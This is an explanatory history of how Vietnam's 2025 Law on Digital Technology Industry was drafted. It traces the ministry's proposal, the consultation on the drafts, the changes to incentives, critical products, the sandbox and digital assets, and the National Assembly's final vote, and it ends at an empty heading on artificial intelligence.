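# The drafting of Vietnam's Law on Digital Technology Industry, 2023 to 2025

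## What the law is and how its proposal was prepared

The *Law on the Digital Technology Industry* (2025), or DTI Law, is a Vietnamese statute that the National Assembly passed on 14 June 2025 as No. 71/2025/QH15. It regulates the digital technology industry, the semiconductor industry, artificial intelligence (AI) and digital assets. It does not cover activities that serve only national defence and security, or encryption work that protects state secrets. It applies to Vietnamese and foreign agencies, organisations and individuals that take part in the industry in Vietnam or have dealings with it.

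Under Article 13, the digital technology industry covers the manufacture of hardware, software and digital content, and services ranging from consultancy and data processing to repair. It therefore includes both phone assembly plants and studios that make educational videos. Much of the law's opening part sets out support for such firms. Article 4 commits the state to incentives on land, credit and tax, to training, and to giving digital products priority in public purchasing.

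The Ministry of Information and Communications (MIC) prepared the proposal and the main drafts. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) took over the drafting when MIC merged into it in 2025. Article 5 of the law makes MOST answerable to the Government for managing the digital technology industry.

### The route of a Vietnamese law

Most Vietnamese laws start in a ministry. Under the procedure that applied when the Ministry of Information and Communications (MIC) began work on this law, a ministry that wanted a new law first had to request permission to draft it by submitting a proposal dossier. Such a dossier explains why the law is needed, reviews how existing law has worked and estimates the effects of each proposed policy. It also contains other ministries' comments, the proposer's replies and a proposal outline, which sketches the future law. Because the Ministry of Finance comments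 on the proposal before a full text exists, disagreements about money tend to arise at this stage.

The dossier goes to the Government (the cabinet under the Prime Minister). If the Government approves it, the law still needs a place on the National Assembly's legislative programme, a resolution that lists the bills deputies will consider and the session for each. The ministry then drafts the law in full, consults on it and revises it. MIC reached this stage in July 2024, when it opened a 90-article text to public comment (the July 2024 draft). It sent a revised text, version 4.0, to the Government in August.

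The draft then undergoes two kinds of scrutiny, whose Vietnamese names are easy to confuse. The Ministry of Justice carries out the appraisal (*thẩm định*), which checks mainly whether the draft is consistent with the constitution and other laws. After the Government sends the bill to the National Assembly, a specialist committee of deputies, called the reviewing committee, carries out the examination (*thẩm tra*) and reports its findings. The Standing Committee, the Assembly's permanent body, also examines the bill before the full Assembly sees it, and again between sessions.

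The full Assembly ordinarily debates a bill at one session and votes on it at the next, and the bill is rewritten in between. The DTI Law followed this pattern. The Assembly received a bill of eight chapters and 73 articles in October 2024 and voted the following June.

A text can change at any of these hand-overs, sometimes by only a few words. VIBonline (2024), a website that publishes draft business legislation, compared version 5.0 of the draft with the text for the Standing Committee. In one, Article 2 applies to organisations and individuals who take part in the industry in Vietnam, and the other adds "domestic and foreign" to the same sentence. The DTI Law uses the longer wording, which makes clear that it covers overseas companies that take part in the industry in Vietnam.

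### Why the ministry wanted a new law

Vietnam already regulated this industry under the Law on Information Technology of 2006. According to dientuungdung.vn's *Thúc đẩy phát triển công nghiệp công nghệ số tại Việt Nam* ("Promoting the development of the digital technology industry in Vietnam"), MIC intended to carry over the parts of the 2006 law that still worked and remove the obstacles that the rest had left in place. It also wanted to turn Communist Party policy on the industry into law and help Vietnamese firms master the main new technologies.

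Thái (2024) gives the fullest account of the 2006 law's problems in *Xây dựng Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* ("Building the Law on Digital Technology Industry"), an article in a Vietnamese law journal. The article draws partly on material from MIC's legal department, so its criticisms are close to the ministry's case for acting, and it includes little from anyone who thought the old law adequate.

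One complaint was that Vietnamese legislation did not define "digital technology" and categorised the information technology industry inconsistently. The official list of economic sectors, which the Prime Minister issued in 2018, did not include the digital technology industry. Officials cannot readily apply incentives to an industry that the law does not recognise, because an incentive has to apply to a defined class of firms.

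Drafters tried more than one way of defining digital technology. A draft in the VIBonline comparison does so partly by listing examples, including AI, big data, cloud computing and the internet of things. Article 3 of the DTI Law has no such list and defines digital technology by function, as the methods, processes and tools for producing, transmitting, storing and otherwise handling digital data, and for digitising the real world. This definition should stay current longer than a list, but it is also broad enough to cover many ordinary electronics.

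According to Thái, the 2006 law also lacked strong measures to build a domestic market for Vietnamese digital firms, especially small and medium-sized ones. Thái says Vietnamese law in general did too little to promote newer technologies such as AI and blockchain, or to deal with new products that fitted no existing category.

The case for the law was economic as well as legal. Vietnam's digital technology industry is large, but much of it assembles goods that foreign companies designed. Thái puts its 2022 revenue at 148.5 billion US dollars and its exports at 136 billion, which would mean that about nine-tenths of sales went abroad. More than 90% of Vietnamese digital firms were small, medium-sized or newly formed, with little money for research. Thái saw a risk that foreign investors would buy up the promising ones, and that automation would erode the advantage of cheap labour before the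 country had trained enough skilled people to replace it.

MIC responded with the slogan "Make in Viet Nam". It deliberately uses "make" instead of the usual "made" to refer to products that Vietnamese firms design and develop themselves, since "made in Vietnam" may mean only that a product was assembled there. The proposal was to give the slogan legal force. Thái reports plans to set criteria for which products qualify, and rules for how public bodies buy, rent and invest in digital products made in the country.

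The Vietnamese share of the industry's revenue was already rising without the law. It reached 31.8% in 2024, up from 21.35% in 2019, according to MIC figures in Công Thương's *Doanh thu công nghiệp công nghệ số ước đạt 152 tỷ USD* ("Digital technology industry revenue estimated at 152 billion dollars"). Total revenue grew by 35.7% over the same period, to 152 billion dollars. The Vietnamese part therefore roughly doubled, from about 24 billion dollars to about 48 billion, and made up about three-fifths of the growth. More than two-thirds of the revenue in 2024 was still foreign value, which supporters of a new law could cite as a reason for it. Sceptics could fairly question whether a law was needed when the Vietnamese part had grown so much without one.

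### The dossier and the Ministry of Finance

Work on the proposal began well before 2023. The consultation letters in MIC's dossier date from June and August 2021. The dossier sorted the planned policies into four groups, and the Ministry of Finance resisted the ones that cost money.

That ministry objected to three of MIC's proposals: tax incentives for the industry, a fixed share of the state budget for digital technology, and new funds to finance it. All three would have left the people who draw up the budget with less discretion. A tax incentive reduces revenue for as long as it lasts, a fixed share commits spending before anyone has compared it with other needs, and a separate fund keeps money outside the annual allocations. In its replies, MIC conceded some points and explained its reasoning on others.

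Despite these concessions, according to Thái, the plans by 2024 again included a guaranteed level of spending on digital technology in the annual state budget and a separate budget line for it. They also included a scheme to let digital firms raise money through crowdfunding and three kinds of fund: one to develop the industry, one for venture capital and one for firms' own investment in digital technology. The drafts that MIC wrote later that year also brought back tax incentives.

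The final text is closer to the Ministry of Finance's 2021 position on the budget share and the funds. Article 11 of the DTI Law, on finance, sets no percentage and creates no new fund. It uses money that other laws already provide for: ordinary development spending, the Investment Support Fund under the investment law, and the state budget for science, innovation and digital transformation. Companies may also draw on their own science and technology funds. The Government is to set out what the science and innovation money may pay for, and the yearly allocation has to follow the general law on the state budget.

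### From agreement in principle to a place on the programme

The Government agreed that a law was needed some time before it was satisfied with the proposal. It agreed on the condition that MIC base the new law on a review of how the information technology legislation had worked in practice. The date of this agreement is uncertain. Thái attributes it to Resolution 13/NQ-CP of 7 February 2023, but describes that resolution as approving the dossier for a decree on personal data, and in the same sentence mentions a Government session on lawmaking in January 2022. The agreement therefore dates from early 2022 or early 2023, in either case after the consultation with the Ministry of Finance.

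On 17 November 2022, the Communist Party's Central Committee issued a resolution on industrialisation that called for prioritising laws on particular industries and named digital technology as an example. This matters a good deal in Vietnam's one-party system, where ministries justify new bills as carrying out Party resolutions.

The proposal was still under discussion in February 2024. On the 24th of that month the Government Office issued Notice 66/TB-VPCP, which recorded the conclusions of the Government's standing members (the Prime Minister and the deputy prime ministers) on several proposed laws, this one among them. Thái, citing the notice, lists six directions for the work. Some are routine, such as learning from other countries and consulting experts. Others touched real weaknesses in the plan:

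- MIC was to make the new concepts clear and explain how the law would relate to the 2006 law, which needed a plan for complete revision of its own.
- It was to check that each policy was feasible.
- It was to show how digital technology would add value to other industries.
- It was to hand more powers to lower levels of government, with the resources to use them, and to cut administrative procedures.

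The new law would replace the 2006 law's provisions on industry and leave the rest in force, so two laws would divide a field that one had covered. Thái argues that this creates no overlap, because the digital technology industry includes the information technology industry and extends it. That holds as long as every rule in the 2006 law is clearly either about industry or about something else. The instruction to plan a full revision suggests that the Government did not want to rely on this division for long.

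The proposal was formally approved, and the law was added to the legislative programme, after this notice and before the bill reached the Assembly in October 2024. MIC worked to a tight timetable and had a complete draft ready for public comment by July, less than five months after the Government's leaders were still asking it to clarify basic concepts.

By then MIC had regrouped its policies, and the four groups of the earlier dossier had become two. Thái gives the contents of both:

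| Group | Component policies |
|---|---|
| Activities, products and services | Industry activities; products and services designed and made in Vietnam; key products and services; critical products and services |
| Securing the industry's development | Market; international cooperation; workforce; finance and incentives; quality management; trials of new products and services; information on the industry; digital data; semiconductor chips; concentrated digital technology zones |

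Many of the fourteen components remained through all the later rewriting. Seven of them each have their own article among the first eighteen of the DTI Law: industry activities, key products, international cooperation, workforce, finance, quality and trials. The trials, usually called a sandbox, are time-limited, supervised tests of products or services that existing law does not cover or would not allow. The law's general policies also promise a mechanism to exclude participants from liability.

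For the workforce, MIC also considered a national digital skills framework, a rule that would let students earn course credit for work on a company's digital products, and incentives for firms that trained students.

Semiconductors were one of fourteen components and were later added to the law's statement of scope as one of its four subjects. AI and digital assets, the other two subjects added to that statement, were not among the components. AI had no more than part of an article at first, and the proposal treated it as one of several new technologies that the industry might produce.

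## The ministry's 2024 drafts and the public consultation

MIC opened its July 2024 draft to comment from 2 July to 2 September, dientuungdung.vn reported. Organisations, companies and individuals inside or outside Vietnam could respond. MIC rewrote the text before the consultation closed. By 29 August a law firm was commenting on version 4.0, which has 22 fewer articles than the July draft and arranges them differently. People who used the full two months to study the July draft were therefore commenting on articles that MIC had already moved or deleted.

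### Who took part

Other ministries gave their views at a working session on 12 August, VietnamPlus reported. Deputy Minister Bui Hoang Phuong represented MIC, along with the department that led the drafting. Officials also attended from the Ministry of Planning and Investment, the Ministry of Finance and the Government Office, which serves the cabinet.

Pham Thuy Hanh, of the Government Office's legal department, advised MIC to concentrate on two policies, investment incentives and experimental licensing, and backed "the highest level of incentives". The Ministry of Planning and Investment was more cautious. Do Van Su, of its Foreign Investment Agency, wanted the rules on digital technology zones (areas set aside for digital firms) to match a law on industrial parks and economic zones that the planning ministry was drafting. The ministry also suggested that MIC hire consultants to review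 each incentive provision, which may reflect doubts about the drafting. VietnamPlus quotes nobody from the Ministry of Finance, which had opposed tax incentives in 2021.

The Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI) and the National Assembly's Committee on Science, Technology and Environment arranged a workshop on version 4.0 for 29 August, so deputies could hear objections from business before the bill formally reached them in October. BMVN, a law firm in the Baker McKenzie network, contributed *Tham luận Hội thảo lấy ý kiến góp ý dự án Luật* (2024) ("Paper for the workshop on the draft law"), which covers AI, customer data and critical products. Another law firm, DNA Việt Nam, submitted *Góp ý dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2024) ("Comments on the draft Law on Digital Technology Industry"), an undated table of amendments to the July text.

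On 19 September, after the consultation had closed, the international recording industry federation (IFPI) was still seeking changes on AI and copyright, according to the press article *Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số cần bảo hộ nội dung* (2024) ("The digital technology industry law needs to protect content").

Neither law firm's paper includes a reply from MIC, and VietnamPlus doesn't report a reply to the officials' advice. The best evidence of MIC's response is therefore version 4.0. Some of its changes match comments, but the comments may not have caused them.

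### The July text

MIC formatted the July 2024 draft like a finished statute, with the heading Quốc hội, *Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* ("National Assembly, *Law on Digital Technology Industry*"). It has 90 articles in six chapters, with half of the articles in Chapter III, on promoting the industry. That chapter includes provisions on a five-year development programme, a national brand, training, recycling and a national committee under a Government leader. Chapter IV covers research, start-ups, the sandbox, semiconductors and AI. The opening and closing chapters contain general rules and the state's management duties.

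The text shows signs of haste. Article 69 cites Article 54 for the rules on extending a trial, but those rules are in Article 72. Article 86 names the provincial authorities but gives them no task, and the article on transitional arrangements contains only a row of dots.

The firm DNA Việt Nam wanted to rename the bill the "Law on Digital Technology Development", because digital technology also matters in farming, health and education. It also asked for definitions of the semiconductor industry and of a digital technology enterprise, and proposed that an enterprise should qualify only if it earned more than about 20% of its revenue from digital products and services. Version 4.0 keeps the title but defines both terms. Its definition of an enterprise is much looser than the firm's, covering any company that carries out at least one listed digital activity, however little of its revenue comes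 from that activity.

### Incentives

Article 20 of the July 2024 draft made the whole industry eligible for investment incentives and reserved the largest for big projects. Data centres and research centres qualified with an investment of at least 2,000 billion dong, about 80 million dollars at the time. Semiconductor projects and the manufacture of "key" digital products needed 4,000 billion dong. A product could count as key if it met strong demand at home and added high value, if it had export potential, or if it helped to digitise the economy.

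Large projects could deduct 150% of their actual research and development spending from taxable income. At the standard corporate tax rate of 20%, a company that spent 100 billion dong on research would save 30 billion dong in tax instead of 20 billion. Experts, scientists and exceptionally talented people on these projects would pay no income tax on their salaries for five years. The projects would pay no land rent for ten years and half the normal rent after that.

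Under other articles, a manufacturer would pay corporate tax at 10% for fifteen years if Vietnamese companies made up at least 30% of the firms involved in production and accounted for at least 30% of the product's cost. The state would cover 30% to 80% of the cost of certain activities to win customers abroad. The articles would also have encouraged banks to favour the sector by loosening rules meant to keep them sound. Banks that lent heavily for key and critical technologies could receive higher lending limits and better ratings, and leave some of these loans out of their risk calculations.

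DNA Việt Nam questioned how the 150% deduction would work, since accounts record only documented costs. This is less of a problem than the firm suggested, because a company can deduct 150% of a documented cost on its tax return without changing its books. Firms would still need instructions, but version 4.0 adds only a reference to accounting rules and other laws.

Version 4.0 keeps the deduction, the five-year exemption and both thresholds. MIC removed the 10% tax rate, the 30–80% subsidy and the favours for banks, and replaced the fixed terms on land rent with a reference to land law. It also added several benefits:

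- Investors in unlisted digital start-ups, chip firms and AI firms would pay no tax on the sale of their stakes for five years after investing.
- Provinces could pay up to 5% of the equipment and relocation costs of new semiconductor and AI projects.
- The 150% deduction would cover semiconductor research of any size.
- Chip designers could receive the incentives for large projects without meeting the capital threshold if they had at least 300 Vietnamese engineers and managers and helped to train 30 highly qualified engineers a year.

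The July text amended only the investment law, apart from changes to the 2006 Law on Information Technology. Version 4.0 amended nine other laws, including those on corporate tax, import duties, land and construction, and its Article 4 gave the new law priority over any existing law that conflicted with it. These changes made the incentives more likely to work, since a tax office might otherwise refuse a benefit that the tax law did not mention, but they also gave more ministries a reason to object.

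The rules on zones changed in a way the Ministry of Planning and Investment might have welcomed. Under the July text, the Prime Minister's decision to create a zone also approved the investment in its infrastructure. Version 4.0 requires approval under the investment law first and lets provincial authorities give it. Do had made a slightly different request, for consistency with a law that did not yet exist.

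### Critical products and foreign ownership

Article 13 of the July 2024 draft restricted business in a way that most of the bill did not. It created a category of "critical" (*trọng yếu*) digital products and services, those with a large effect on the national interest, the economy or the country's technological capacity. A product could qualify in any of three ways:

- as an essential part of a nationally important information system, a telecoms core network or the control system of other important infrastructure;
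- as a digital platform with many users that collected and stored data on Vietnamese citizens;
- as a product of national strategic importance.

The Prime Minister would publish the list. Companies that made, owned or supplied a listed product would need state approval to sell, export or transfer it to a foreign partner. They would also need approval to sell 25% or more of their charter capital to foreigners, directly or indirectly, and foreign investors could not hold more than 49% in total. The restriction addressed the fear in Thái's article that foreign investors would buy up promising Vietnamese firms.

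The article also had obvious drawbacks. A start-up with a popular app could need permission to sell a quarter of itself to a foreign fund just as it became valuable. The article did not define "many" users, and "national strategic importance" could cover almost anything. It also did not set out what would happen to a platform that foreigners already controlled.

DNA Việt Nam asked for the rule to specify a number of users, so that officials could not each interpret it differently. Its main request was to remove platforms from the category of critical products. The firm argued that businesses would inevitably rely on platforms increasingly, and that treating them as critical products could slow the country's digitisation.

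Version 4.0 drops platforms and telecoms core networks. It also drops both ownership rules: the 49% cap and the approval required to sell a quarter of the company. The firm had asked for platforms to be removed, but its comments did not object to the ownership rules, so MIC must have had another reason to remove those. Combined with the new tax exemption for investors, removing the ownership rules would have made it much easier for early backers to sell their stakes to foreign buyers.

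The one restriction kept in version 4.0 was in Article 12, which still required Vietnamese organisations and individuals to get state approval before selling, exporting or transferring a critical product to a foreign partner. BMVN objected that this would add an administrative procedure, raise costs and interrupt the business of private firms that already worked with foreign partners, and that it could discourage foreign investment. The firm proposed applying the requirement only to state-owned enterprises. That would have exempted private companies but left a gap, since they can also supply the control system of a power grid. A narrower list of products would have met the objection without leaving that gap.

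### Digital assets and customers' data

Article 10 of the July 2024 draft gave the first definition of digital assets. It described them as digital technology products that people create, issue and transfer on a blockchain, a shared record that also proves who owns them. They had to have a price and carry property rights. The article listed security tokens, which work like shares or bonds, as well as payment tokens, utility tokens and mixtures of these. The Ministry of Finance would lead work on the rules.

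Version 4.0 uses the term "crypto-assets" (*tài sản mã hóa*) and defines them as electronic records that use blockchain, another distributed ledger or similar technology. MIC removed the list of tokens and the Ministry of Finance's leading role. Each ministry and province would manage crypto-assets in its own field or area, and the Government would issue detailed rules later. The new definition was less likely to go out of date, but the changes left investors without an obvious regulator and postponed deciding how to treat each kind of token.

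The rule on moving customers' data became stricter. The July text required providers of digital products and services to enable customers to move their data to a competing product of the same type. Version 4.0 required providers to supply the tools for this and dropped the limit to products of the same type. BMVN wanted to delete the clause. It pointed out that the comparable right in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers only personal data, while the draft covered all of a customer's digital data without explaining which data belonged to the customer. Providers could also face incompatible formats or have to reveal trade secrets, and the draft gave them no grounds for refusing a request. These are good reasons to add exceptions and a clearer definition, but weaker reasons to delete the clause, because customers who cannot take their data with them are less free to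 change provider.

### What MIC cut and moved

Version 4.0 has eight chapters and 68 articles. MIC achieved much of the reduction by merging provisions:

| Subject | July 2024 draft | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| National brand | An article of its own | One item in the development programme |
| National committee for the industry | Two articles | One clause |
| Information system and database | Seven articles | Four articles |
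| Semiconductors | A section of five articles | A chapter of three articles |
| AI | A section | A chapter |
| Sandbox | A section of nine articles | A chapter of ten articles |

Version 4.0 omits two provisions that were in the July text. One created a licence for refurbishing used digital products that Vietnam bans from import, and let refurbishers sell them within the country. The other made the Government responsible for managing flows of digital data across the border and required firms to report on those flows.

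Version 4.0 would also repeal fourteen full articles of the 2006 Law on Information Technology, up from eight in the July draft. The Government's leaders had asked MIC in February to explain how the two laws would fit together, and the longer list of repeals reduced the potential for overlap.

### The sandbox

The Government Office had named experimental licensing as one of the two most important policies, and MIC heavily revised the sandbox but kept the basic idea of a supervised trial limited in place, scale and time. A participating company had to warn users of the risks and report every six months, and taking part did not license it to sell the product on the open market.

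| Rule | July 2024 draft | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Innovative digital products and services with high potential | Products and services that combine digital technologies with each other or with another field |
| Longest initial trial | Two years | Three years |
| Extension | Once, with no stated length | Once, for up to three years |
| Time to assess a valid application | No limit | 90 days |
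| Protection from liability | Participating firms | Participating firms and the officials and agencies that approve trials |

Under version 4.0, a trial could now last six years. The July draft allowed an extension only if the legal framework was still incomplete 60 days before the trial ended. Version 4.0 also let a firm apply because it wanted more time, though the authority still had to agree. A company could build a business on a temporary permission in six years, but version 4.0 let the authority end a trial once a law covered the product, or if a serious and unforeseen risk arose that nobody could fix.

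MIC also changed who could approve trials. Under the July draft, ministries could approve trials in their fields and provinces could approve trials in their territory, so their powers could easily overlap. For example, a drone delivery service in Da Nang might fall under the city or the transport ministry. A firm that did not know where to apply could ask MIC. MIC would then report to the Prime Minister, who would choose a body to handle the application.

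Version 4.0 assigns the power to approve trials first by location. A province approves trials within its borders, whether in a high-tech park, a digital technology zone or elsewhere. A ministry approves trials that cross provincial borders and fall within its field. The Prime Minister decides when responsibility is unclear or fields overlap, and MIC receives and assesses those applications. Trials in Hanoi follow the Capital Law. These powers still overlap when a trial in one province touches two ministries' fields, since both the province and the Prime Minister could decide on it.

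The protection for officials addressed their incentive to refuse trials. The July draft already protected firms that followed the rules from having to compensate the state for damage and from administrative or criminal penalties. Firms lost this protection if they knew, or should have known, of a danger and neither reported it in time nor took adequate steps to limit the harm. The draft did not protect the officials who approved trials. They were to permit things that existing law did not allow and could be punished if a trial went wrong, so their safest decision was to refuse.

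Version 4.0 exempts the approving bodies and their officials from administrative and criminal liability, and from civil liability for damage that a trial causes, provided they followed the sandbox chapter. Their protection is broader than the firms' because it has no exception for dangers they knew about and covers damage to anyone, whereas the firms' civil exemption covers only damage to the state. An injured user could still claim against the firm but would have little chance against the authority that approved the trial.

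## From government appraisal to the final vote

The Ministry of Justice had to appraise MIC's draft before the Government could submit it as a bill. The Government sent the bill to the National Assembly on 25 September 2024, under Submission No. 492/TTr-CP. The bill had 73 articles, up from 68 in version 4.0, which MIC had submitted in August.

Some of the rewording is the kind that appraisals tend to produce, though other ministries could equally have asked for it. Version 4.0 exempted products and services made specially for defence and security. The Government's bill exempted any that served those purposes, which could have included the sale of ordinary laptops to the army. The Assembly later narrowed the exemption to activities that serve only those purposes.

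### The Standing Committee's questions

The Standing Committee first discussed the bill on the afternoon of 8 October 2024, during its 38th session. Nguyen Manh Hung, then the minister in charge of MIC, presented it for the Government. According to Vietnam Hội nhập's *Vietnam to boost digital tech sector with new law* (2024), he said the bill's main aim was to make digital technology a vital sector of the economy, and he promised the sector the most favourable environment.

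The Committee on Science, Technology and Environment, which had helped to arrange the August workshop on version 4.0, reviewed the draft law and gave its examination report at the same session. In its written conclusion, the Standing Committee then raised issues about the law's name, its scope, its overlap with the 2006 law and the feasibility of its new mechanisms.

The Government's leaders had raised the last two points in February, and MIC's revisions since then had not resolved them. The name stayed the same in every later text, as it had after DNA Việt Nam proposed changing it.

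The full Assembly first debated the bill at its eighth session, which ran from 21 October to 30 November 2024. One law firm dates this debate to 6 January 2025, but the Assembly was not sitting then. Deputies did not vote at this stage, and the reviewing committee took charge of revising the text.

### A new ministry and a Party resolution

Two resolutions changed the policy context before the committee finished. On 22 December 2024 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, issued Resolution 57 on science, technology, innovation and digital transformation, which called for at least 3% of the annual state budget to go to those fields. The Assembly followed on 19 February 2025 with Resolution 193/2025/QH15, which set up special mechanisms on a trial basis.

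The other event was the merger of MIC into MOST on 1 March 2025. MOST took over responsibility for the bill, but the minister stayed the same because Nguyen Manh Hung became head of the merged ministry. The revised text named MOST in place of MIC.

The merger also made one ministry responsible for both the bill and several related laws. The official legal database lists the laws on standards, product quality, technology transfer and science under Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ, the Vietnamese name of MOST. Without the merger, MIC would have had to negotiate with another ministry over rules that touched these laws. After March, the same ministry could decide which law should contain a rule, which probably made it easier to move the sandbox out of the bill later.

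### The committee's March text

The reviewing committee (Ủy ban KH,CN&MT) sent its revision to the Standing Committee for comment in March 2025. Its *Bảng so sánh dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* ("Comparison of the drafts of the Law on Digital Technology Industry") places the revision beside the Government's bill.

The committee rewrote the statement of scope. The Government's version mentioned the industry's activities, its development, and the rights and duties of those involved. The committee added digital technology firms, digital technology zones, the sandbox, semiconductors, AI and digital assets. Most of these were already in the drafts, so the change mainly made the first article match the rest of the law.

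In the Government's bill, digital technology "included" information technology, so the new law would have covered the whole subject of the 2006 law. The committee replaced this with the definition by function that the DTI Law now uses. The new wording doesn't mention information technology, which makes the overlap between the two laws less visible. But the overlap is not much smaller, because the definition covers the storage and transmission of digital data, which is much of what information technology does.

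Article 4 of the Government's bill gave the new law priority over any other law or Assembly resolution on the same subject, and a later law could depart from it only if that law expressly provided for it. The committee limited the priority to laws passed before the new one took effect, but still required later laws to specify where they departed from it. By the end of April the whole article had been dropped, which left Vietnam's ordinary rule that the later of two Assembly laws prevails.

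Much of the shortening came from merging pairs of articles. Footnotes by Ủy ban KH,CN&MT identify four such mergers:

| Subject | Government's bill | March 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| State management of the industry | Chapter VII (Articles 69 and 70) | Article 6 |
| International cooperation | Articles 29 and 30 | Article 7 |
| Development programme | Articles 42 and 43 | Article 8 |
| Standards and certification | Articles 20 and 21 | Article 9 |

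These mergers removed four articles and a chapter but kept most of the rules. The new article on the development programme still listed twelve things the programme had to contain, from market forecasts to a network of representatives abroad. The text was also unfinished. Its policy on shared infrastructure gave digital technology zones as an example, followed by a row of dots.

### The text for the ninth session

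The next full text, draft 5.9, is dated 29 April 2025 and has seven chapters and 57 articles. It was ready for the Assembly's ninth session, which opened on 5 May.

By then the drafters had made deeper cuts. They had reduced the twelve-item list for the development programme to a general description, leaving MOST to write the programme and the Prime Minister to approve it. They had moved the definitions of software, hardware and digital content into the article on industry activities. They had also replaced the national digital skills framework that MIC had once considered with only encouragement to train people to recognised international standards and a commitment that MOST would publish information about skills.

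The bill left other details for the Government to settle by decree, under clauses that end nine of the first 28 articles. Some of these details determine who benefits. For example, the bill exempted "high-quality" digital workers from personal income tax for five years but left the Government to decide who was high-quality, so a company could not tell from the text whether its own engineers would qualify.

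The bill became shorter, but the support it offered became more generous:

| Subject | Version 4.0, August 2024 | Draft 5.9, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax deduction for research | 150% of the cost, for large projects and semiconductor research | 200% for all companies; 300% for small and medium-sized ones |
| Direct grants | Up to 5% of the equipment and relocation costs of new semiconductor and AI projects | Up to 10% of total investment in certain large projects for key products, chips or AI data centres |
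| Five-year income tax exemption | Experts, scientists and exceptional talent on large projects | High-quality workers in digital technology zones, on key product, chip or AI projects, or in training |
| Semiconductors | Three articles | Five articles |

Under the research deduction, a small company taxed at 20% that spent 1 billion dong on research would save 600 million dong in tax, compared with 200 million under an ordinary deduction. The earlier version 4.0 would have given the company nothing extra unless it worked on semiconductors or had a very large project.

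Draft 5.9 also included provisions to help skilled people move between companies and the state. A highly qualified Vietnamese employee of a digital firm could join the civil service without the usual examination. Officials who had left for such firms could return on terms at least as good as before, and each side could lend staff to the other. Foreign specialists would not need work permits and could receive residence cards for up to five years. Scientists at public institutes could help found and run companies based on their research if they finished their assigned work and the head of the institute agreed.

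Digital technology zones would receive the incentives that investment law reserves for the poorest areas. In zones built with state money, the province could approve a company's project without a land auction or tender. This would save investors time but remove the competition that helps a province get a fair price for its land.

The semiconductor policy also changed. The Government's bill had concentrated on specialised and AI chips. To make Vietnam a semiconductor centre in the global supply chain, Draft 5.9 set out a path from research and design through packaging and testing to manufacture, with exceptional incentives for foreign investors. Its new articles offered support to companies that joined this supply chain and to those that supplied chip projects in Vietnam.

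Two of the rules BMVN had criticised remained in a different form. The drafters had renamed critical products "restricted-transfer" products, and a company would still need approval to transfer them to a foreign partner. The definition remained very broad, the Government would decide which products it covered, and private firms received no exemption.

Draft 5.9 weakened the rule on moving customers' data. Version 4.0 had required providers to supply tools for moving data to a competitor, but draft 5.9 only barred them from putting commercial, technical or other obstacles in the way. The clause also defined the data customers could keep as data generated by using the product, which addressed part of BMVN's complaint that nobody could tell what belonged to the customer. A provider could probably comply without helping customers move their data, so customers with large amounts of data might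 still find it hard to leave.

Refurbishment, which MIC had dropped from version 4.0, again had its own article. Another clause let companies and other organisations import used machinery for training and research.

#### The budget share

Resolution 57's influence is clearest in the article on finance. Draft 5.9 funded the digital technology industry from the 3% of state spending set aside for science, technology, innovation and digital transformation, and repeated the resolution's wording that this share would rise as development required. It also required ministries and provinces to list spending on the industry as a separate budget line.

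The 3% was for all of these fields, and the article did not specify the digital technology industry's share. Even so, the article brought back the kind of commitment that the Ministry of Finance had resisted in 2021. The final law leaves out the percentage, but this omission did not cancel the Party's target.

Resolution 68, the Politburo's resolution on the private economy, is dated 4 May 2025, five days after draft 5.9, so it cannot explain that draft's tax breaks for small companies. It could have affected only the last six weeks of revision, when it gave deputies who favoured private business a new Party text to cite.

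### The sandbox and digital assets

The sandbox changed more than any other mechanism, both in the conditions for a trial and in where the rules were set out. In the March text, a trial could cover a product that no rule governed or one that departed from existing rules. Draft 5.9 mentioned only permission to depart from existing laws, resolutions, ordinances or decrees. This narrower purpose makes sense if companies are already free to sell products that no law forbids, but a company unsure whether any rule applied would have found it harder to know whether to ask for a trial.

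Liability was another difficulty. The March policy article promised to exempt participants from it when the trouble had "objective causes", meaning causes outside their control. Draft 5.9 dropped that condition from the general policy and left the details to a separate article. The draft also prohibited companies from using fraud to obtain the exemption. The sandbox chapter now had four articles, down from ten in version 4.0, covering the mechanism, user protection, rights and duties, and liability.

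The Assembly then removed the chapter. Article 8 of the DTI Law refers the sandbox to the law on science, technology and innovation. Deputies voted on the DTI Law on 14 June but did not approve the other law, No. 93/2025/QH15, until 27 June. Most of the rules for a sandbox trial are therefore outside the DTI Law.

The bill gained a chapter on digital assets. Version 4.0 had used the narrower term "crypto-assets", and in March the committee added digital assets to the law's scope. It also added long definitions of blockchain and distributed ledgers. Draft 5.9 omitted both definitions and had two articles on digital assets, one defining them and one on managing them.

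The DTI Law distinguishes virtual assets from crypto-assets and treats securities and digital forms of official currency separately. It defines the legal status of digital assets more clearly than MIC's drafts did, but the Government still has to write the detailed rules, and the law alone does not provide everything an exchange or investor would need.

### The May debate and the vote

The Assembly debated the revised bill in full session on 9 May 2025. Le Quang Huy, who chaired the reviewing committee, presented its report on the revisions. Báo Nghệ An reported that Nguyen Van Chi, deputy head of the Assembly's Economic and Financial Committee, objected to the number of references and amendments to other laws in the bill. The Assembly was considering some of those laws at the same session. Chi asked the drafters to keep checking the amendments to ensure they were consistent and workable.

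The bill's article on quality relied on the laws on technical standards and product quality, both of which the Assembly was amending. It passed the changes to the standards law on 14 June, the same day as the DTI Law, and those to the product quality law on 18 June. An amendment drafted in April could refer to wording that no longer existed by the end of June. Because the priority clause had been removed, a later law that conflicted with the DTI Law would also override it.

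One answer to Chi's objection was to move rules into the laws being revised, most clearly those on the sandbox. The final text has one sandbox article instead of four, which accounts for three of the six articles cut after draft 5.9 and for the drop from seven chapters to six. The other three articles were cut from elsewhere in the bill.

On 14 June the Assembly passed the law, which has six chapters and 51 articles. Of the 445 deputies present, 441 voted for it, according to People's Army Newspaper's *Law on Digital Technology Industry, amended Law on Chemicals adopted*. Huy again presented the revisions and described policies to attract investment in research, build national and regional infrastructure, and gradually master digital technologies. The Government's bill already included the aim of gradually mastering technology, while the wording on national and regional infrastructure dated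 from the committee's March text.

A few provisions of the DTI Law took effect on 1 July 2025 and the rest on 1 January 2026. The science, technology and innovation law, to which Article 8 refers, took effect on 1 October 2025, three months before most of the DTI Law.

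## How artificial intelligence became a separate chapter

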